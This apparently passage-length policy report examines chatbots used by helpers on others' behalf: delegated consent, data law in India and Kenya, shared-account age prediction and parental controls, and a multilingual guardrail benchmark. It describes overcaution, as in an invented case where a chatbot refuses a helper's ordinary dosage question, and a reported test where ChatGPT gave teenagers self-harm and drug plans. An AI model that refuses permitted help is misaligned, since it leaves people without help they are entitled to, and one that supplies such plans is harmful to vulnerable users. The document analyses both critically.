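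A more recent study found that people were careful about what they delegated. For *The Role of User-Agent Interactions on Mobile Money Practices*, Sowon, Luhanga and colleagues (2023) interviewed 72 people, half in Kenya and half in Tanzania, between July and September 2022. Of these, 41 mentioned sending someone in their place, transacting from a distance or having the agent pay a recipient directly. One person in Kenya sent a brother to deposit money but would not have sent him to withdraw money, because that would have meant giving him the PIN. Others started the withdrawal themselves and sent someone only to collect the cash. Some phoned the agent first to say who was coming.

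People also had ways of checking on the agent. Customers who could not read their balance withdrew everything to count it. One Tanzanian customer would give the agent a phone number but not its owner's name, then wait for the agent to read out the name on the screen. If the name was right, the agent had entered the right number.

These precautions had drawbacks. When an agent paid a recipient directly, the confirmation message went to the agent, so the customer had no proof of payment. Some agents kept customers' phone and ID numbers to make later transactions easier. The interviews rely on self-reports, and participants may have understated how often they shared a PIN because they knew they weren't supposed to. Sowon and colleagues warn that the counts do not represent the two populations.

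Telling people to keep a PIN secret doesn't help someone who needs another person to enter it. In Uganda, MSC (2022) found that responsible providers gave mobile-money agents material on managing PINs, and recommended adding structured training on data protection. Training could make an honest agent more careful, but it would not give the customer a way to check what the agent had entered.

Applying this to AI agents is an inference. The point most likely to carry over is that a correct PIN, or a tap on "Confirm", proves only that somebody with access approved the action. An AI agent could improve on a mobile-money menu by explaining a payment aloud in the beneficiary's language before anyone approves it, but it could also be worse, because one approval may cover many actions.

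### What the law says about consent through another person

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires consent to be free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous, and given through a clear affirmative action. The consent has to come from the person the data is about, with two exceptions. A parent or lawful guardian consents for a child, and if a person with a disability has a lawful guardian, the guardian consents for them. The Act has no equivalent rule for a capable adult who cannot read or has no phone. Its main duties were due to start in May 2027, under rules issued in November 2025.

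The Act lets people give and withdraw consent through a "consent manager", but this is a registered company, so a nephew or shopkeeper would not qualify. A deployer might argue that the nephew was the beneficiary's agent under ordinary contract law, which lets one adult act for another and doesn't always require a written agreement. The Act does not settle whether that would be enough. In a dispute, the deployer must prove that it gave proper notice and obtained valid consent, and a log of the nephew's tap would be weak evidence of either.

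In India, a deployer may use data without relying on consent if a person has voluntarily provided it for a stated purpose and has not indicated that she doesn't agree. This could cover a woman who dictates her symptoms so that a chatbot can answer, but it is less clear whether it covers one who told her neighbour about them without knowing that the neighbour would type them into a chatbot.

Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 recognises helpers more explicitly. It allows a person whom the data subject has "duly authorised" to exercise her rights, which include seeing, correcting and deleting data. Giving consent is not one of the listed rights, so a deployer that relied on this provision for consent would be going beyond its wording. The Act defines consent as an indication of the data subject's own wishes, and the organisation using the data has to prove that she consented. Organisations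 must normally collect data directly from the person it concerns. One exception is when she has agreed to its collection from another source, and a helper is arguably such a source.

Both Acts exempt what individuals do with data for personal or household purposes. A son who types in his mother's symptoms is therefore unlikely to be breaking either law, and the legal risk falls mainly on the deployer.

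### When delegated consent is good enough

People routinely, and often sensibly, rely on others for decisions they don't fully understand. Someone who asks an accountant to file her taxes doesn't read the tax code. Popuri and colleagues criticize delegation but accept that it often gives people access they would not otherwise have. A deployer that refused to serve anyone without direct, individual consent would probably exclude the people who most need a helper.

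Direct consent can also be worse than delegated consent. The Ugandan customers put their own thumbprints on the form, but they knew less about what they were agreeing to than a woman whose well-informed daughter decides for her. If a deployer made health workers read out two pages of terms on every visit, many patients would agree just to get to the end.

A person can trust a helper without knowing what the helper will decide. In the Indian study, a 56-year-old woman asked her nephew whether a video-call app was safe, and he told her that everyone used it. He was probably honest, but he hadn't told her whether the app was safe. She could reasonably trust that he meant well, but that trust was a poor reason to believe he had checked the app.

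Delegated consent is reasonable if the beneficiary chose the helper, knows roughly what the helper may agree to, and can change her mind. It is stronger when the decision is small and easy to reverse. A mother takes little risk when she lets her daughter handle "whatever the phone asks" while looking up a recipe. That permission should not extend to a loan or the storage of an HIV test result.

Checking consent through a helper fails when the helper gains from a "yes", as a mobile-money agent earning a fee does, or when the beneficiary has nobody else to ask. It also fails when she would want to keep the information from the helper. A woman with an abusive partner cannot safely authorise him to decide what happens to her messages, and she may not be safe saying so in front of him. A deployer that cannot rule out these situations should ask for less data and fewer permissions, because rewording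 the consent prompt will not make them safe.

### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can test most of this in a few days, using invented data for anything sensitive and small sums for payments.

1. List every prompt in the system, including the ones that appear only once. For each, write down whose data, money or name it affects and who normally taps the button. Any prompt where these are different people needs the remaining checks.

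2. Watch real pairs of helpers and beneficiaries use the system. Afterwards, speak to the beneficiary alone and ask what the phone wanted, who will get the information and what would have happened if she had refused. "He said it was normal" means that the information did not reach her.

3. Press "Deny" on each request and see what still works. If the chatbot can answer a question about diet without storing the conversation, refusing storage should not block the answer.

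4. Have the beneficiary refuse while the helper is willing. The helper should be able to record her refusal and carry on using the system for himself. If the only options are "Allow" and closing the app, the system is treating their two decisions as one.

5. Before a test payment, give the helper a payee's number without the name, as the Tanzanian customer did. The helper should be able to read out the name and the amount before approving. If the prompt shows neither, he cannot relay them.

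6. Approve one action, end the session, and ask for a similar action the next day without the beneficiary there. Another prompt should appear. If it doesn't, find out which tap gave lasting permission and whether anyone explained that to her.

7. Ask the beneficiary to withdraw her consent without the helper's phone. A phone number or a visit to the clinic would be enough, provided that staff can find her data, which may be filed under the helper's account.

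8. Take 20 consents from the deployer's records and try to establish who agreed, in what language and to what. If the record contains only an account number and a time, it cannot show that a beneficiary agreed to anything.

Even if none of 30 test pairs fails, the true failure rate could be almost 10%, because a system that fails one time in ten would pass 30 independent trials about 4% of the time. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a chatbot that stores recipes, but if an agent spends a beneficiary's money, the reviewer should test more pairs and treat even one unexplained approval as a reason to delay the launch.

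## Checking protections that depend on the account or device

A chatbot provider may estimate the account holder's age, let a parent restrict a teenager's account, or alert the parent when the teenager seems to be in danger. These account-based protections treat everything typed under one login as one person's words.

Protections that depend on the account can still work on a shared phone. If a brother and sister use one phone but sign in to separate accounts, the provider can still estimate each one's age and keep their conversations apart. The protections start to fail when the two share a login, or when one of them types for somebody else. Surveys of phone sharing therefore don't measure how many people share a chatbot account.

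| Protection | Signal | Whom the system takes it to describe |
|---|---|---|
| Age prediction | Topics, times of use, age of the account, stated age | The account holder |
| Parental controls | An accepted invitation between two accounts | A teenager and a parent |
| Distress alerts | Worrying messages in a linked teenager's account | The teenager |
| Memory | Facts saved from earlier conversations | Whoever is typing now |
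| Chat history | All past conversations under the login | The account holder |
| Suspension | Conversations that break the provider's rules | The account holder |

The examples below come from ChatGPT. OpenAI's age prediction covers ChatGPT's consumer plans, so a charity that builds a WhatsApp chatbot on an OpenAI model can't assume that it protects the chatbot's users. The charity would have to design its own protection, probably tied to a phone number, which several people may also share.

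### Age prediction

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account probably belongs to someone under 18. It uses the person's stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day the person is usually active, and patterns of use over time. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general conversation topics. The estimate can override a stated date of birth, and it can change later.

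Since 18 August 2026, OpenAI has also used the estimate to decide who gets ChatGPT for Teens, a mode of the ordinary app. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), people enter it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the system estimates that they are under 18. The mode has stricter limits on content about self-harm, violence, eating disorders, dangerous activities and sex. ChatGPT is not supposed to use romantic language or imply that it has feelings. It also reminds teenagers to take breaks and steers them away from ready-made homework answers.

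A teenager who doesn't get this mode could miss important protection. The Pioneer's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens with stronger safety protections* (2026) describes an earlier test in which researchers posed as vulnerable teenagers. ChatGPT typically warned them against risky behaviour, then gave them detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury.

On a shared account, the signals come from more than one person. Suppose a father sends 70 messages a month and his daughter sends 30. Labeling the account as an adult's leaves her 30 messages without teen protections, while labeling it as a teenager's puts teen restrictions on his 70. A more accurate model would not solve this, because no single label is right for both. OpenAI could try to estimate age separately for each conversation, but a question about blood-pressure tablets reveals little about who typed it.

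Helping someone can also skew the age estimate when only one person uses the account. A girl might ask about her neighbours' pensions and cataracts, which are topics more typical of an adult, or a retired teacher might look up homework for local children, as a teenager would. OpenAI's descriptions don't give the weight of each signal, so it is hard to say how much this matters.

The process for correcting a wrong age estimate creates another problem if a family shares an account. When the system moves an adult into teen mode, he gets an email and a prompt to verify his age through Persona, an identity-checking company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. Once Persona confirms that he is 18 or older, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops predicting the user's age. This works well for a sole user, but when a father shares the account with his daughter, verifying his age also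 removes her protections and turns off the age prediction that might have detected her.

When OpenAI is unsure of someone's age, it applies the safer experience. This would help the daughter only until her father got tired of the restrictions and took the selfie to lift them.

A correct age estimate helps only if the teen mode itself works. When the mode launched, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* how well OpenAI detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age. They wrote for Common Sense Media, a US organisation that rates technology for families. In October 2026 the organisation rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for under-18s after testing more than 4,000 prompts, according to webindia123's *ChatGPT poses Unacceptable Risk to teens, finds Common Sense Media study* (2026). A reviewer should therefore check separately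 whether the right person gets the teen mode and whether the mode protects that person.

### Parental controls and distress alerts

ChatGPT's parental controls require two accounts. The parent or the teenager sends an invitation by phone number or email, and the other accepts it. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* lists the settings that the parent can then manage, including sensitive content, saved memories, voice, connected health data and "quiet hours", when the teenager can't use ChatGPT. The parent can't read the teenager's conversations.

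A girl who uses her father's account has no account to link, so he can't use these controls. If she has her own account but they share a phone, each may be able to act as the other. He could accept the invitation for her, and she could open his account and cancel her quiet hours. She could also change some other settings there by asking ChatGPT and pressing "Allow". Either of them can unlink the accounts at any time. OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager unlinks them, but the message might arrive on the shared phone while she is using it.

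Quiet hours apply to the teenager's account and not to the phone. At midnight she could simply switch to her father's account.

Distress alerts also depend on the link. According to *Introducing parental controls*, when OpenAI's systems detect that a teenager may be at risk of self-harm, a small team of trained people reviews the situation. If they find signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parents by email, text message and phone notification, unless the parents have opted out. Alerts now also cover possible eating disorders. According to OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction*, the company may involve the police in a rare emergency if it can't reach a parent.

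The reviewers have to use what somebody typed to work out who is in danger. This is fairly clear from "My cousin has stopped eating", but not when a helper types the cousin's own words, "I have stopped eating". The alert describes the type of concern without including any of the conversation. That protects the teenager's privacy, but it can leave out the detail that would have pointed to the cousin. The parents may still learn that the concern is about the cousin if they follow OpenAI's advice to talk to their child and listen without judgement.

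Adults have a separate option called Trusted Contact, which lets them choose one person for OpenAI to notify about a serious concern involving suicide. If a man's nephew uses the man's account to write about his own suicidal thoughts, the contact could get a message about the man instead of the nephew.

### OpenAI's blueprint for India

OpenAI acknowledged the problem of shared phones in its Teen Safety Blueprint for India, released in February 2026. NDTV's *"Blackout Hours" And More Tools In OpenAI's Teen Safety Blueprint For India* (2026) reports that OpenAI cited the RATI finding that 62% of Indian teenagers use shared devices. The company accepted that sharing makes traditional safety tools ineffective, because they often assume a private device with one user. Creative Brands' *OPENAI UNVEILS TEEN SAFETY BLUEPRINT FOR INDIA* adds that most such tools also assume an English speaker.

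The blueprint's main response was to turn protections on by default. OpenAI would estimate people's ages and use protective settings when it lacked enough information. Parents could also link their account to their teenager's through an email invitation, turn off memory and chat history, set "blackout hours" and get alerts about self-harm.

With default protections, parents don't have to find and understand a setting. The defaults help much less when people share an account or device, because OpenAI still has to decide which protections each account gets. The blueprint also suggested that age estimates might rely on operating systems or app stores. On a shared phone, that could make the problem worse by giving every app the age of whoever set up the phone.

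OpenAI has since added invitations by phone number. This should help the many Indian teenagers who have no email address of their own, but a teenager may have only her father's number to give. The current list of parental controls includes a switch for saved memories but not one for chat history, although the blueprint offered both.

OpenAI is also holding workshops for Indian parents, carers and teachers, partly to learn how families use AI, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI launches Open Dialogues initiative to address AI youth safety in India*. It could ask attendees how many people in their family share a login.

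### Memory, chat history and suspensions

Memory lets a chatbot save facts from one conversation and use them in another. Someone who uses it only for themselves doesn't have to mention a nut allergy every time. But if a health worker uses it for forty patients, the chatbot could mix up their medical details. Suppose she types "no allergies" while asking about one patient, and the chatbot applies that the next day when she asks which antibiotic another patient can take. She might not notice, because the answer would look complete. A deployer should turn memory off for people who help many others, or keep a separate memory for each beneficiary.

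A neighbour's question also stays in the helper's chat history, where the helper's husband can read it months later if he borrows the phone. The neighbour usually can't see the history or delete anything from it.

A provider may suspend an account when its conversations break the rules. If a shopkeeper uses his account to help his neighbours, and his nephew uses it to ask for help with an attack, the shopkeeper and his neighbours could all lose access, while the nephew might only have to borrow another phone. OpenAI notifies a linked parent when it deactivates a teenager's account for conversations about acts of violence, but it has no list of the neighbours who depend on a shopkeeper's account. Before closing an account, a deployer that runs its own chatbot should find out how many people rely on the account and, where possible, block the dangerous conversation and speak to the account holder.

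### A granddaughter's questions on her father's account

In this invented case, Nila is 15 and lives with her father, Ravi, and her grandmother, Kamala. Ravi owns the family's only smartphone, and Nila uses it in the evening. Kamala has diabetes and has started leaking urine, but has not told her son. She asks Nila to find out whether her tablets could be the cause. Nila opens ChatGPT on Ravi's account and types, "I am 71 and have diabetes. Can my tablets make me leak urine?"

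The age estimate is likely to be "adult" because Ravi gave his real age and has had the account for two years, and Kamala's question is unusual for a teenager. Nila's homework might have shifted the estimate toward "teenager", but Ravi verified his age in March, so the system no longer predicts it. When Nila later asks about losing weight for herself, she gets the adult version of ChatGPT.

If memory is on, the system may wrongly save that Ravi, the account holder, has diabetes. He could then get odd advice about his own diet. He would probably notice, and might ask why the chatbot treats him as diabetic. That could reveal Kamala's secret even if Nila had deleted the conversation, unless she had also deleted the saved memory.

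Ravi can also find the question in the chat history if his mother hasn't deleted it. He may guess that she asked it, because nobody else in the house is 71.

A week later, Kamala says she is tired of living, and Nila types that in too. Ravi gets no parental alert, because his account isn't linked to a teenager's. If he has made his brother his trusted contact, the brother may receive a message suggesting that Ravi is suicidal.

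Giving Nila her own account and linking it to Ravi's would change the results.

| Protection | On Ravi's account | On Nila's own linked account |
|---|---|---|
| Age estimate | Adult, so Nila gets no teen protections | Probably a teenager, although Kamala's questions may confuse it |
| Memory | Kamala's diabetes may affect Ravi's answers | Kamala's diabetes may affect Nila's answers |
| Chat history | Ravi can read Kamala's question | Ravi can't read it from his account, but he can if Nila leaves hers open |
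| Distress alert | None to a parent, but possibly one to Ravi's brother about Ravi | Possibly one to Ravi about Nila |

Nila is clearly better off with her own account. Kamala gains some privacy from her son, but the system still attributes her age, illness and distress to someone else. She also gets her medical information through an app with settings meant for a 15-year-old.

### How people keep a shared phone private

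Women in South Asia were finding ways to protect their privacy on shared phones before chatbots were widely used. *Understanding the online safety and privacy challenges faced by South Asian women* (Bursztein, Sambasivan and colleagues, 2019) summarises a study that Sambasivan led and published in 2018. Between May 2017 and January 2018, the researchers interviewed 199 people who identified as women, alone or in groups of three, in local languages. Of these, 103 lived in India, 52 in Pakistan and 44 in Bangladesh. They included students, farm workers, maids, teachers and bankers.

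Relatives borrowed the women's phones, inspected them, or helped the women use them. About half of the women accepted inspection as a way to avoid viruses or unwanted attention, while the other half felt coerced. The researchers found five ways women kept some privacy.

1. Phone locks. 58% regularly used a PIN or pattern. This stopped strangers but seldom stopped close relatives or friends.

2. App locks. 29% used apps that put a password on particular apps or folders. A woman could then lend her phone without showing everything on it, but the lock sometimes led to the question "What are you hiding from me?"

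3. Deletion. 64% deleted individual messages, photographs or searches, and 16% deleted whole threads or histories.

4. Private mode, in which a browser does not save the pages visited. Most of the women did not know what it did or where to find it, and some associated it with having something to hide.

5. Avoidance. Some women never installed certain apps. For example, 24 had bank accounts that their husbands didn't know about, and many of them kept banking apps off their phones.

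These percentages apply only to the people interviewed and are not estimates of how common the practices are in any of the three countries. The interviews also predate today's chatbots, but people's reasons for hiding something from a relative have probably changed less than the apps have.

Some of the women's methods would work badly with a chatbot. A medical representative in Kanpur cleaned up her video recommendations by searching for five or six videos on other subjects, but asking a chatbot six harmless questions would not remove a saved fact about a pregnancy. Other women quickly closed an app when someone came near, and some believed this erased the record, but closing a chatbot leaves the conversation in its history.

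Research in Bangladesh found similar tensions. In *Digital Privacy Challenges with Shared Mobile Phone Use in Bangladesh*, Ahmed, Haque and colleagues (2017) studied 72 people and found that families shared phones out of custom as well as economic need, and that power within the family affected whether women could keep their data private. In *Everyone Has Some Personal Stuff* (2019), Ahmed and colleagues had 21 people use a design with two accounts for three weeks. The owner could give the password for one account to a relative who asked to look, and keep the existence of the other secret. This addresses one weakness of app locks, their visibility, but it fails if the relative finds the secret account.

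Sometimes the helper sets up the account. Munyendo, Acar and Aviv (2023) interviewed customers and managers of cybercafes in Kenya, where people pay to use a computer and often get help with online services. The study's title, *In Eighty Percent of the Cases, I Select the Password for Them*, comes from one manager's estimate, not a measured rate. As with the Ugandan mobile-money PINs, the helper knows the password, and the customer may need his help to get back into her own account. If a cybercafe manager set up a chatbot account for a customer in the same way, he could read everything she later asked on it.

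### When a record protects one person and exposes another

A parent worried about a child may want to see the child's chat history. An auditor needs a similar record to check whether a health chatbot gives safe advice. But a woman whose husband inspects her phone may need her chat history to disappear.

Suppose a woman asks a clinic's chatbot what to do about a missed contraceptive pill, gets the wrong answer, and deletes the conversation. If she becomes pregnant, she has no evidence for a complaint. If deleting it also removed the clinic's copy, an auditor can't find the mistake, and the chatbot may repeat it to other women. But if she can't delete the conversation, her husband might read it.

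A deployer can reduce this conflict by treating the list on the phone separately from its own copy. The woman could clear the list immediately, while the clinic kept a copy for a few months that only its auditors could open. She would have to agree to this, and the button would have to make clear that it deletes the conversation only from the phone, because the label "Delete" alone would mislead her.

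Keeping a copy is not always worth the risk that staff will misuse it, someone will steal it, or a court will demand it. If exposure could lead to violence or prosecution, the deployer should probably keep nothing and let auditors test the chatbot with invented questions. Invented questions would miss some mistakes that real conversations reveal, but beneficiaries should not have to risk their safety to make an audit easier.

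OpenAI's parental controls can alert parents without showing them the conversation. This is a reasonable compromise when the teenager has her own phone, but on a phone she shares with her parents, it protects her privacy only if she signs out.

### Where account protections work well

The case for these protections is strong when people have their own phone and account, as many do. Months of use indicate a person's age better than a single question about algebra, which could come from a pupil, a parent or a teacher. A teenager can't escape an account-level restriction by starting a new conversation. The system can also send an alert to someone linked to the account, which it couldn't do if each conversation stood alone.

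Default protections are useful because many parents never turn on parental controls. The Family Online Safety Institute's *Parental Controls for Online Safety are Underutilized, New Study Finds* (2025) reports that only 47% of parents used these controls on smartphones, based on a nationally representative US survey of 1,000 parents and 1,000 children aged 10 to 17. Torney and Radesky argue that such controls don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them. If fewer than half of American parents use the controls, a deployer in rural India should not count on families setting them up.

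Account protections fail on shared accounts, but it is better to keep them and find out which people they miss than to remove them. Treating every shared account as a child's would also be a mistake, because it would restrict the adults who use those accounts, including women with no other private source of health information.

### Testing with more than one person

A reviewer can't test age prediction properly in an afternoon, because it depends partly on the account's age and on patterns of use. A better test uses three new accounts over at least a month. One tester follows an adult's script on the first account, another follows a teenager's script on the second, and both use the third. Both testers can be adults, provided that teenagers help write the teenager's script. If the third account enters the teen mode, the tester playing the adult verifies their own age, and the other tester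 then repeats the teenager's riskier questions. The difference in the answers shows how much protection the teenager lost because of the verification.

Testing a chatbot's memory takes two days. On the first day, one tester types "I have no allergies". On the second, another tester uses the same account to ask which antibiotic is safe, without mentioning allergies. The chatbot fails if it relies on the first tester's statement.

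To test chat history, the reviewer can hand the phone to a third person for five minutes and ask what they learned about the two testers. The testers then delete their conversations and repeat the exercise with someone new, who should also check notifications and saved memories for anything a suspicious relative could find.

Testing alerts needs more care, because a fake emergency could take reviewers away from a real one. A deployer can show parents a sample alert and ask who they think is in danger and what they would do next. If they all name the account holder, the alert should say that the message may have been about somebody else. The reviewer should also note which phone the alert would arrive on and who normally carries it.

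To check the effect of suspensions, the deployer can choose ten busy helpers and ask what their beneficiaries would do if each helper's account closed tomorrow. Suspending a health worker is an inconvenience if all forty of their patients could go to a colleague, but if the nearest alternative is a day's travel away, the deployer needs a replacement ready before it closes the account.

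## Checking refusals when the request is for someone else

When the helper types a question, the model can answer it, refuse, or answer in part. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company adopted a refusal style called "safe completion" in September 2025, which in practice means leaving out the dangerous part of an answer and giving the rest.

The model decides whether to refuse without knowing who is present. It has only the request, the rest of the conversation, the account information and the deployer's instructions, and any of these can be misleading when a helper uses the system for someone else.

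### What the model has to go on

"How many of these tablets can my neighbour take?" is more useful in one way than "How many can I take?", because it shows that the person typing may not know the patient's age or other medicines. It also raises the possibility that the person typing wants to drug the neighbour. If the helper types the neighbour's own words, including "I", the request doesn't show that two people are involved.

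The words change again when the helper translates. Hindi speakers with a bad headache may say that their head is bursting, and a literal English translation could prompt emergency advice. Omissions are probably more dangerous. Suppose a woman tells her grandson that her chest feels heavy when she climbs stairs, and he types "my grandmother gets tired". Nothing in that message suggests she needs a doctor urgently, so the model may give her tips on sleep.

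Earlier messages can also mislead the model. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. A person writes that they have lost their job, can't pay the rent and want to know where to buy a rope. The model should treat this as a possible sign of suicide risk. But a shopkeeper who asks questions for his customers in one long chat could send the same messages if one customer has lost his job and the next wants to tie up a goat. That mistake would do little harm, since the shopkeeper would only get some unnecessary concern. It would do more harm if it made the model wary of every later question about medicines.

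The account is no more reliable, because its age estimate and saved history mostly describe the helper.

The deployer's instructions are usually the best way to correct all this, because the deployer knows things the model can't infer. A charity can write, "The person typing is a community health worker asking about a patient." OpenAI's models are supposed to give a developer's instructions more weight than a user's. OpenAI also separates hard rules, which nobody outside the company can override, from defaults that developers and users can change. Under the 2025 Model Spec, a clinic could relax the default caution about medical advice for trained staff, but it could not switch off the ban on instructions for serious harm. An instruction about who is typing can also become false, for example when the health worker's son borrows the phone.

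### Who counts as the user

OpenAI defined a user as someone who uses one of its products or an application built on its models. That makes the helper the user and the beneficiary a third party. The company acknowledged that in applications built by other developers, the model "has no way of knowing" whether there is a separate end user, or how the messages relate to what that person sees.

OpenAI's Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, with OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's. The person the user is helping has no place in this ranking. If she says "don't put my name in", the model can follow that instruction only if the user types it.

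Under the 2025 rules, the model should still consider third parties' likely goals and preferences when it interprets a request, prefer actions that cause little disruption to non-users, and protect people's private information. In one example, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the model should avoid a flat "no", partly because the user may be a parent with a child listening. The same reasoning applies to a woman listening while her daughter-in-law reads out an answer about her pregnancy.

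Other rules favour the person typing. The model may push back when a request goes against the user's best interests, but the beneficiary's interests may differ. When a user supplies a document to translate or summarise, the model should assume the user has permission to share it. This lets a daughter get her mother's test results translated, but it would also let a man read results his wife had hidden from him.

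OpenAI updated the Spec in December 2025 and August 2026, then reorganised it on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a document organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says another is care, which means attending to the circumstances of the people affected. A new subsection covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform the model's understanding of what people want. The "people affected" include a beneficiary, which is an improvement, although this protects her without giving her a say.

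The older rules are probably still a fair guide to the rest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new version with an earlier one and considers them similar in philosophy and practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the model what to do in difficult cases. Such cases include requests from a helper whose motives are unclear.

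Anthropic's equivalent document is its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026. It names three "principals" whom Claude has to help: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and end users. A deployer is an operator and a helper is an end user, but a beneficiary who never types to Claude is not a principal. The list defines whose requests Claude works on, not how much care Claude owes to everyone else.

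Anthropic also wants Claude to treat users as intelligent adults who can decide what is good for them. This principle fits poorly when someone uses Claude for another adult, because the user is then deciding what is good for that person.

Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always reflect the constitution, and OpenAI wrote in 2025 that its models did not yet fully reflect the Spec. A reviewer can use these documents to decide what to test, but still has to test the models to see how they behave.

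### Three ways to fail

A model can refuse a legitimate helper. In an invented example, Farida's neighbour has a sore knee and a strip of 500 mg paracetamol tablets. Farida types, "My neighbour is 60. How many of these can she take in a day?" The chatbot replies that it can't give medical advice about another person and that the neighbour should see a doctor. Many packets give the usual limit for a healthy adult, which is eight tablets in 24 hours with at least four hours between doses. A good answer would give that limit and ask whether the neighbour has liver disease, weighs very little or takes anything else that contains paracetamol. The refusal doesn't make the neighbour safer, because she still has the tablets and has to guess how many she can take.

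OpenAI made a useful distinction in 2025 when it said that its models may ask questions to get an answer right, but should never ask users to explain their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. A model may therefore ask "Does she have liver disease?" but not "Why do you want to know?", since anyone planning harm would lie in reply to the second question.

A model can also answer a helper who is acting against the beneficiary. Imran types, "My aunt can't read. Write a note from her asking the clinic to send her test results to my phone." The chatbot writes the note. His aunt never asked for this, and Imran is only curious about her health. A nephew whose aunt had asked for the note would have typed the same words, so a more careful model could not have caught Imran, and a model that refused would have let down nephews who were really helping. The chatbot could suggest that the clinic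 phone the aunt to confirm, but the clinic would have to do it.

A model can refuse correctly without the person who needs help learning why or where to go instead. Lakshmi has a sore throat and some antibiotics left over from last year, and she asks her son to find out whether she can take them. The chatbot declines to approve them, explains that antibiotics don't help with most sore throats, and says she should go to the clinic if she has trouble swallowing. Her son tells her only, "It won't tell me," and she takes the antibiotics. Health workers in the Rajasthan trial faced a similar choice about what to pass on when their chatbot replied that it didn't know.

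| Failure | What the deployer's log shows | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a legitimate helper | A refusal | Asking the same question in the first person |
| Answering a helper who acts against the beneficiary | A helpful answer | Checking with the beneficiary before anyone acts on it |
| Refusing correctly, but the reason gets lost | A correct refusal | Asking the beneficiary what she heard |

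A deployer that tracks only its refusal rate could therefore draw the wrong conclusion. Cutting refusals would help Farida but not Imran's aunt or Lakshmi.

### Refusals in African languages

Many helpers and beneficiaries speak languages in which models are much worse at recognising danger. In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) tested this in English and ten African languages, including Amharic, Hausa, Swahili, Yorùbá and isiZulu. Grok 3, an AI model, wrote scenarios set in the relevant countries, with two harmless and two harmful requests for each. Three native speakers labelled every request as safe or unsafe. Google's translation software translated the requests into the African languages, and reviewers corrected the translations. The test set has about 1,000 requests per language.

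The first task was to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. The researchers measured performance with F1, a score that combines precision and recall. Specialised guardrail models, which screen messages for a chatbot, did worst, and nearly half of them scored 53.1% or lower. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful requests, while other guardrail models tended to flag harmless ones. Commercial general-purpose models mostly did well, although DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores differed by about 15 points between English and the African languages. AfriqueQwen3.5 9B, an open model adapted for African languages, averaged 90.6%. Sorting requests into ten categories of harm was harder, and no model reached 60%.

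Azime and colleagues then scored the replies of ten models, using GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge and checking a sample by hand. Four of the models show the range of scores, which are out of 100.

| Model | Safety, African languages | Safety, English | Language quality, African languages | Language quality, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96.7 | 98.8 | 86.2 | 99.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 82.7 | 87.8 | 69.0 | 93.3 |
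| Gemma 4 31B | 68.5 | 87.5 | 46.8 | 73.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.2 | 76.0 | 8.4 | 74.1 |

If a charity picks a small open model to save money, the model could lose most of its safe behaviour in the language the charity's beneficiaries speak, while GPT-5.6 Luna loses only about two points.

The researchers also found many cases of what they call "incidental non-assistance", in which the model fails to help because its reply is garbled, incomplete or irrelevant. A test that checks only whether the model gave dangerous information would count such a reply as safe. A helper who receives one has to interpret it, and might fill the gaps with a guess that the beneficiary mistakes for the chatbot's advice.

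A bilingual helper might get safer answers from a weak model by typing in English. But the test used complete English requests, and someone translating in a hurry at a shop counter may leave something out.

AfriGuard doesn't record whether a request is for the person typing or for someone else, so applying its results to people who ask on another's behalf is an inference. Its requests are also tidier than real messages. The judge and the top-scoring model both belong to the GPT-5.6 family, which may have raised that model's score.

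The way a helper describes the beneficiary could matter, as could the language of the request. Leading chatbots give less accurate information to users with lower English proficiency, less formal education or origins outside the United States, according to MIT News' *Study* (2026), which reports research from the MIT Center for Constructive Communication. A health worker might add "my patient never went to school" to get a simpler answer, and get a less accurate one. She would do better to ask for short sentences and leave out the patient's schooling. The finding dates from February 2026, before the release of the GPT-5.6 models in AfriGuard, so current models may behave differently. AfriGuard is newer, but it varies the language, not the user's education.

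### A pilot that redirected dangerous questions

GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in extreme poverty, has tried referring people with dangerous questions to a call centre. Its *The robots work at night* (2026) describes a pilot in rural Rwanda. Alongside one-time transfers of about $1,000, the charity offered recipients a ChatGPT-powered WhatsApp chatbot that it developed with the company Turn.io. Between November 2025 and April 2026, 832 recipients sent 21,169 messages, voice notes, photos and menu taps, about 25 each. In a separate post, GiveDirectly says it offered the chatbot to 832 people, so it is unclear how many declined.

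Recipients could ask anything. GiveDirectly expected questions about business plans and its own programme, and got them, but people soon began asking about marriages, illness and whom to trust. Some asked on behalf of others. When a parent asks "Why does my child cough at night?", the parent is a helper and the child is the beneficiary. GiveDirectly doesn't report how often helpers or shared phones were involved.

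When recipients enrolled, staff told them that the team might review their conversations, and that using the chatbot was optional and did not affect payments. The team anonymises the data before analysing it. The staff's explanation is a reasonable way to get a recipient's consent, but a neighbour whose illness she later asks about was not there to give consent.

On dangerous topics, the chatbot replies only by telling the person to contact GiveDirectly's call centre. It also flags questions about self-harm, abuse and other safety issues to the call-centre team, who monitor conversations and can contact the recipient themselves. This is much better than a bare refusal because it tells people where to go and lets staff ask who is in danger, which the chatbot can't work out from "I have stopped eating". GiveDirectly tested difficult cases before the launch but says it is still learning in this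 area.

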